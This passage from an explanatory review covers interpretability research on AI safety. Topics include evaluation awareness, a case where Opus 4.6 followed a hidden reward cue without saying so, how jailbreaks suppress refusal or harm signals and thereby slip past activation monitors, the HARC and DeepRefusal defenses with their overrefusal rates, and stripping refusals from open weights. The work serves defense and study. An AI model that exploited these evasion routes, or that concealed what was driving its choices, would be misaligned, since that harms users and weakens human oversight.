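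CalcSnippets' *Natural Language Autoencoders Are the Kind of Interpretability Breakthrough* relays Anthropic's figures, in which the readout found awareness of being tested in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified (a programming benchmark), 16% in a test involving destructive code, and under 1% in real conversations. The method counts a transcript if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so errors add up quickly. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test in 0.5% of its descriptions, the method would flag 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, of transcripts. The low figure for real conversations suggests that such errors are much rarer, at least on everyday text, but they could be more common on text that looks like a benchmark.

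A hidden state might encode only that a question has the format of a well-known benchmark, and the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, could add the conclusion that this is an evaluation. Its descriptions usually get the general theme right, but they often add false details about the text, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions. The researchers therefore put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur at several tokens.

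One simple case provides causal evidence. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, while its system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results at a single token made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't involve any particular answer, so what the readout described was apparently affecting the model's choice.

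No such experiment links awareness to scores on capability tests, and the effect could go in either direction. Some descriptions on SWE-bench mention the benchmark by name. A model that recognizes a benchmark may have seen its solutions in training, which would make its score too high. The International Network advises evaluators to report any awareness a model states, but says a model may be aware without stating it. It considers measuring unstated awareness an open research problem.

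## Jailbreaks and defenses when recognition and refusal are separate

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a tuned model to answer a request it would normally refuse. When a model refuses a plain question about how to rob a bank, its hidden states usually already encode what the question asks. The jailbreak therefore only has to change what controls the answer, without teaching the model anything.

A refusal doesn't prove that the model understood the request, because models sometimes refuse over a single alarming word, such as "kill" in "How do I kill a Python process?" A model can also understand a request it can't carry out, in which case even a successful jailbreak produces a useless answer.

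An invented example shows two ways a jailbreak could work. Let h be the harm signal at the end of the request and r the refusal signal just before the answer. Normally r = 2h, and the model refuses if r is above 1. A plain harmful request has h = 1 and r = 2, so the model refuses. One jailbreak lowers r directly by 1.5, which leaves h = 1 and r = 0.5. A second jailbreak lowers h to 0.4, so r falls to 0.8. The model answers in both cases, but a monitor that flags every request with h above 0.5 catches only the first.

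### Evidence for each effect

Zhao and colleagues found the first effect in tuned models. When they repeated their hidden-state comparison using jailbreak prompts, the states at the template's last token were generally closer to those for requests the models answered. At the request's last token, some of the prompts still looked clearly harmful.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found evidence for the second effect, as successful jailbreaks noticeably reduced how harmful the prompt appeared in the model's activations. They also extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make very different classes less effective, and they suggest that the classes share a mechanism. That result fits either effect, because a direction that only restores refusal would work against any jailbreak, whether or not the harm signal had dropped.

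The two findings can both be true if different jailbreaks work differently. *HARC* compared three kinds of jailbreak in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, measuring both signals before the answer and again while the model was writing it.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | High | Low | High |
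| Rewords the request | Below harmless requests | Active | High |
| Hides the request in code | Near harmless requests | Near harmless requests | Moderate |

The persona jailbreak matches the first effect, and the other two match the second. With rewording, the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. This doesn't fit the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, and evidently that direction alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses. The pattern also varies between models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, both signals stayed moderate to high under persona and reworded prompts.

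A model may recognize that a request is harmful even when its harm signal is low. The harmful and harmless requests used to find the harm direction came from different datasets, so the direction may partly track vocabulary, which rewording changes. The model must also have encoded what the user wanted, or it could not have given a harmful answer.

The high signals during the answer are also less surprising because by then the model is processing harmful text it has just written, and the plotted values come from the token where each type of answer peaked. These signals still give a defense a second chance to detect harm.

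A jailbreak that lowers only the refusal signal defeats ordinary refusal training, but a monitor of the harm signal still works. A jailbreak that lowers the harm signal also defeats that monitor and any training that relies on the harm signal to trigger a refusal. A defense then has to use other information, such as the text of the answer.

### Monitors that read the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues turned their finding into a monitor called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by whether the hidden state at the last token is closer to the harmful or the harmless group, and a developer could cut off the answer when it detects harm. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen 2, Latent Guard classified 75% of prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B.

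All of those prompts were harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so it doesn't flag everything. Its value still depends on its false-alarm rate in ordinary use. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 75% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would catch 75 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

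In a post about their work, Zhao and colleagues write that harmfulness directions may differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Among the tokens they examined, requests clustered by harmfulness only at the request's last token. A monitor that uses only one harmfulness direction could therefore miss some kinds of harm, and it has to read the right token.

Monitors of this kind need little extra compute, because they reuse hidden states the model has already produced. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives this as the main advantage over using a second language model as the monitor. It also finds that probes trained on short inputs do badly on long ones, and studies four ways to reduce the problem. Cybersecurity is a difficult test, because requests for help with an attack closely resemble requests for help with defense.

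*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe that monitors a model's activations, using outside data and without adjusting the probe's thresholds. The probe caught most, but not all, of the successful attacks that an external red team had recorded. On 3,217 harmless sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, it raised more false alarms than language models that judged whole sessions, although the comparison isn't exact because the probe checks continuously.

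Long sessions make false alarms hard to avoid. If a monitor makes n independent checks, each with probability q of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 0.01% and 10,000 checks, that is 63%. Real errors within a session aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but a threshold that works for single requests can be too sensitive for long sessions.

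### Do monitors detect harm or wording?

The earlier results on unfamiliar requests showed that a probe can do very well on its own dataset and badly on others. *False Sense of Security* tested whether this happens because probes learn wording. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. Probes also classified 40–80% of safe XSTest requests with alarming words as harmful.

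Adjusting the threshold may not be enough to fix such a probe. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, flagged 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 5.4% of the harmless ones in Dolly, so at that threshold it did worse than flagging requests at random.

These experiments show what the probes learned, which may be less than what the models encode. In the bread experiment, the training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions from Alpaca or Dolly. A simple classifier based on words and short phrases separated such data almost as well as the probe, so the probe could do nearly as well without learning anything subtler. Training on matched pairs like those in JailbreakBench would make relying on wording less useful.

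The choice of layer may also matter. *False Sense of Security* mainly used the last layer, where the hidden state mostly serves to choose the next token, though it also compared earlier layers. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses linear probes to find safety-related neurons in many layers and combines them with a weight for each layer.

David and Fomin (2026), who work for the security company Zenity, offer a further reply in *Prompted to Discriminate*. After the user's message, they add a short instruction asking the model to classify the message, and use a probe to read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the answer. They tested each probe on datasets excluded from its training, with 13 datasets in all. The average AUC rose by 3.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B and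 0.6 in Qwen 3.5 9B, where it was already high.

Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped the Llama and Gemma probes about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". A request to classify seems to make the relevant information easier to read, even when it doesn't mention harm. David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that their probe reads true harmfulness. They describe their detection rate at 1% false alarms as similar to that of earlier work, in which a probe caught 43% of harmful cases and the best language-model monitor caught about 55%. Because such monitors miss around half of the harmful cases, they can't be the only defense.

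Some failures come from the threshold, and developers can fix these more easily. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that benign updates to a model can change a frozen probe's false-alarm rate while barely affecting how well it ranks requests. Testing only the ranking missed most of the updates that damaged the probe's performance, but estimating the false-alarm rate from a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of them. This check works for changes in the model, but it can't detect when a monitor misses a new kind of attack, because it uses only harmless prompts.

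The objection therefore holds for simple probes trained on narrow data. The replies show that better data, readouts and thresholds can reduce the problem, but they don't show that a monitor responds to harm itself.

### Training both signals to rise together

A monitor leaves the model unchanged and blocks its answer from outside. The training method HARC tries to make the model itself refuse whenever it detects harm. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the template's last token and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training reduces the penalty

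L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive value of either signal. A similar penalty applies to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that the model can still refuse if it detects harm late. Other terms train the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

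The researchers call this coupling, but the formula adds two separate penalties. It does not make the refusal signal depend on the harm signal, though training may produce that dependence.

The next table shows average results on four kinds of jailbreak. The paper calls its harm measure an attack success rate, but it is a judge's average rating from 1 to 5, rescaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. The last column gives the share of safe XSTest requests that each model refused.

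| Model and training | Harm, all jailbreaks | Harm, requests in code | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 0.43 | 0.35 | 11% |
| Llama, ordinary refusal training | 0.16 | 0.46 | 24% |
| Llama, circuit-breaking | 0.12 | 0.28 | 11% |
| Llama, HARC | 0.09 | 0.29 | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unchanged | 0.63 | 0.42 | 9% |
| Qwen, ordinary refusal training | 0.26 | 0.51 | 34% |
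| Qwen, circuit-breaking | 0.51 | 0.39 | 6% |
| Qwen, HARC | 0.13 | 0.34 | 3% |

HARC greatly reduced harmful answers in both models. The models also refused fewer safe requests than their original versions, and their average scores on general benchmarks barely changed. RepBend, another method in the comparison, lowered Qwen's harm score to 0.02 but made the model refuse every safe request.

The penalties on the two signals account for only part of the improvement. The researchers also trained models with only the two ordinary terms, one for writing refusals and one for preserving predictions on harmless text. On three of the jailbreaks, this training alone produced about 70% of HARC's reduction in Llama and about half in Qwen.

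HARC increased unnecessary refusals in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. In Qwen 2.5 72B, refusals of safe XSTest requests rose from 0.4% to 3.5%, and refusals on CoCoNot, a second test of unnecessary refusal, rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. In Llama 3.1 70B, refusals on CoCoNot rose from 2.0% to 7.4%.

Requests hidden in code remained the hardest for HARC, with a harm score of 0.44 in the 72B Qwen model even after training. This is expected from the second effect, because HARC strengthens existing signals and these prompts produce almost no harm signal before the answer. The researchers didn't test attackers who know how HARC works and design prompts against it.

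### Training a model to refuse without its usual direction

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, a method that prepares a model for the first effect. During training, it blocks the model's refusal direction at random places in the network and still requires the model to refuse harmful requests, so the model has to learn other ways to refuse.

The method selects each layer with probability p, then selects each token within those layers with the same probability. At the chosen value of p = 0.5, it blocks the direction at any given layer and token with probability 0.25. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop and refuse partway through such an answer.

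The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training, both when requests were hidden in code and when the evaluated model's own refusal direction was blocked. It also shows how many harmless requests the trained model refused and how its score changed on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten.

| Model | Requests in code | Refusal direction blocked | Harmless requests refused | MT-Bench |
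|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87% → 0.2% | 93% → 0.2% | 29% | 6.9 → 5.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49% → 0% | 90% → 37% | 22% | 5.1 → 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87% → 74% | Not reported | 9% | 6.6 → 5.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 90% → 0% | 79% → 0% | 31% | 5.4 → 4.6 |

The defense works very well in Llama 3 and Gemma. In Llama 3, Xie and colleagues also blocked refusal directions that they had computed in other ways, and the attack success rate stayed at or below 1.3%. So the defense doesn't seem to depend on which refusal direction they block.

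The random blocking made Llama 3 more resistant to harmful requests hidden in code. When the researchers trained the model with harmful starts but no blocking, these requests still succeeded 47% of the time. With blocking but no harmful starts, they succeeded only 5% of the time, although the training data contained no such attacks. But when an answer began harmfully, the model trained without harmful starts continued it that way in 84% of tests.

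Llama 3 learned to refuse even with its usual refusal direction blocked, after one pass through a dataset with only 2,000 harmful examples. This suggests that the information about harm was still available elsewhere in the network. But the model may partly have learned to refuse anything that looks suspicious. It refused 20% of harmless requests without blocking, 29% at p = 0.5 and 50% when training blocked the direction everywhere.

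The refusal rates in the table come from requests that resemble harmful ones, so they would be lower in ordinary use. The study doesn't report these rates for the original models, so the total increase in refusals is unclear. Ordinary refusal training did worse on this test in three of the four models. The lower conversation scores are a clearer drawback, though ordinary refusal training also lowered them.

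The clearest failure is Mistral, where requests hidden in code still succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 15% after circuit-breaking. If Mistral has no harm signal for these requests, training new routes from that signal to refusal would not help, but the researchers did not measure whether the signal was present.

### Public weights and pretraining data

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals. If a developer keeps the weights private, users can reach the model only through a service where the developer can run monitors, adjust thresholds and close accounts. Once the weights are public, a user can run the model without the monitors, and the developer can't recall the copies.

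When the *HARC* researchers retrained their protected model on harmful examples, its protection disappeared about as quickly as that of ordinary refusal training, while circuit-breaking lasted somewhat longer. They suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a few directions, which is also why it preserves the model's abilities. Xie and colleagues did not study fine-tuning attacks.

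Developers considering publishing a model's weights should therefore judge the model by what it can do without refusals. A low rate of harmful answers in the released version mostly shows how it will respond to users who don't modify it. That still has some value, since many people will use the model as released.

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the network and teaches the model not to use it. Filtering the pretraining data leaves the model with much less of that knowledge, so an attacker who removes its refusals gains little and has to supply what is missing. Anthropic's experiments with removable modules, described earlier, suggest that this can make a real difference, at least in small models.

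Filtering training data works better for specialized knowledge, such as how to make a particular weapon, than for general skills such as programming or persuasion, which a useful model needs. In cybersecurity, a model learns attack and defense from the same texts. Users can add missing information back by putting it in the prompt or training the model on it.

Filtering pretraining data could also weaken recognition. HARC and monitors of the harm signal both depend on what the model already represents as harmful, and some of that probably comes from pretraining texts about harmful subjects. A model trained without any text about a dangerous chemical may not recognize a request for it as dangerous. Developers could keep texts that explain why a subject is dangerous and remove those that explain how to do the harm, but they would need to test whether the model still recognizes harmful requests.
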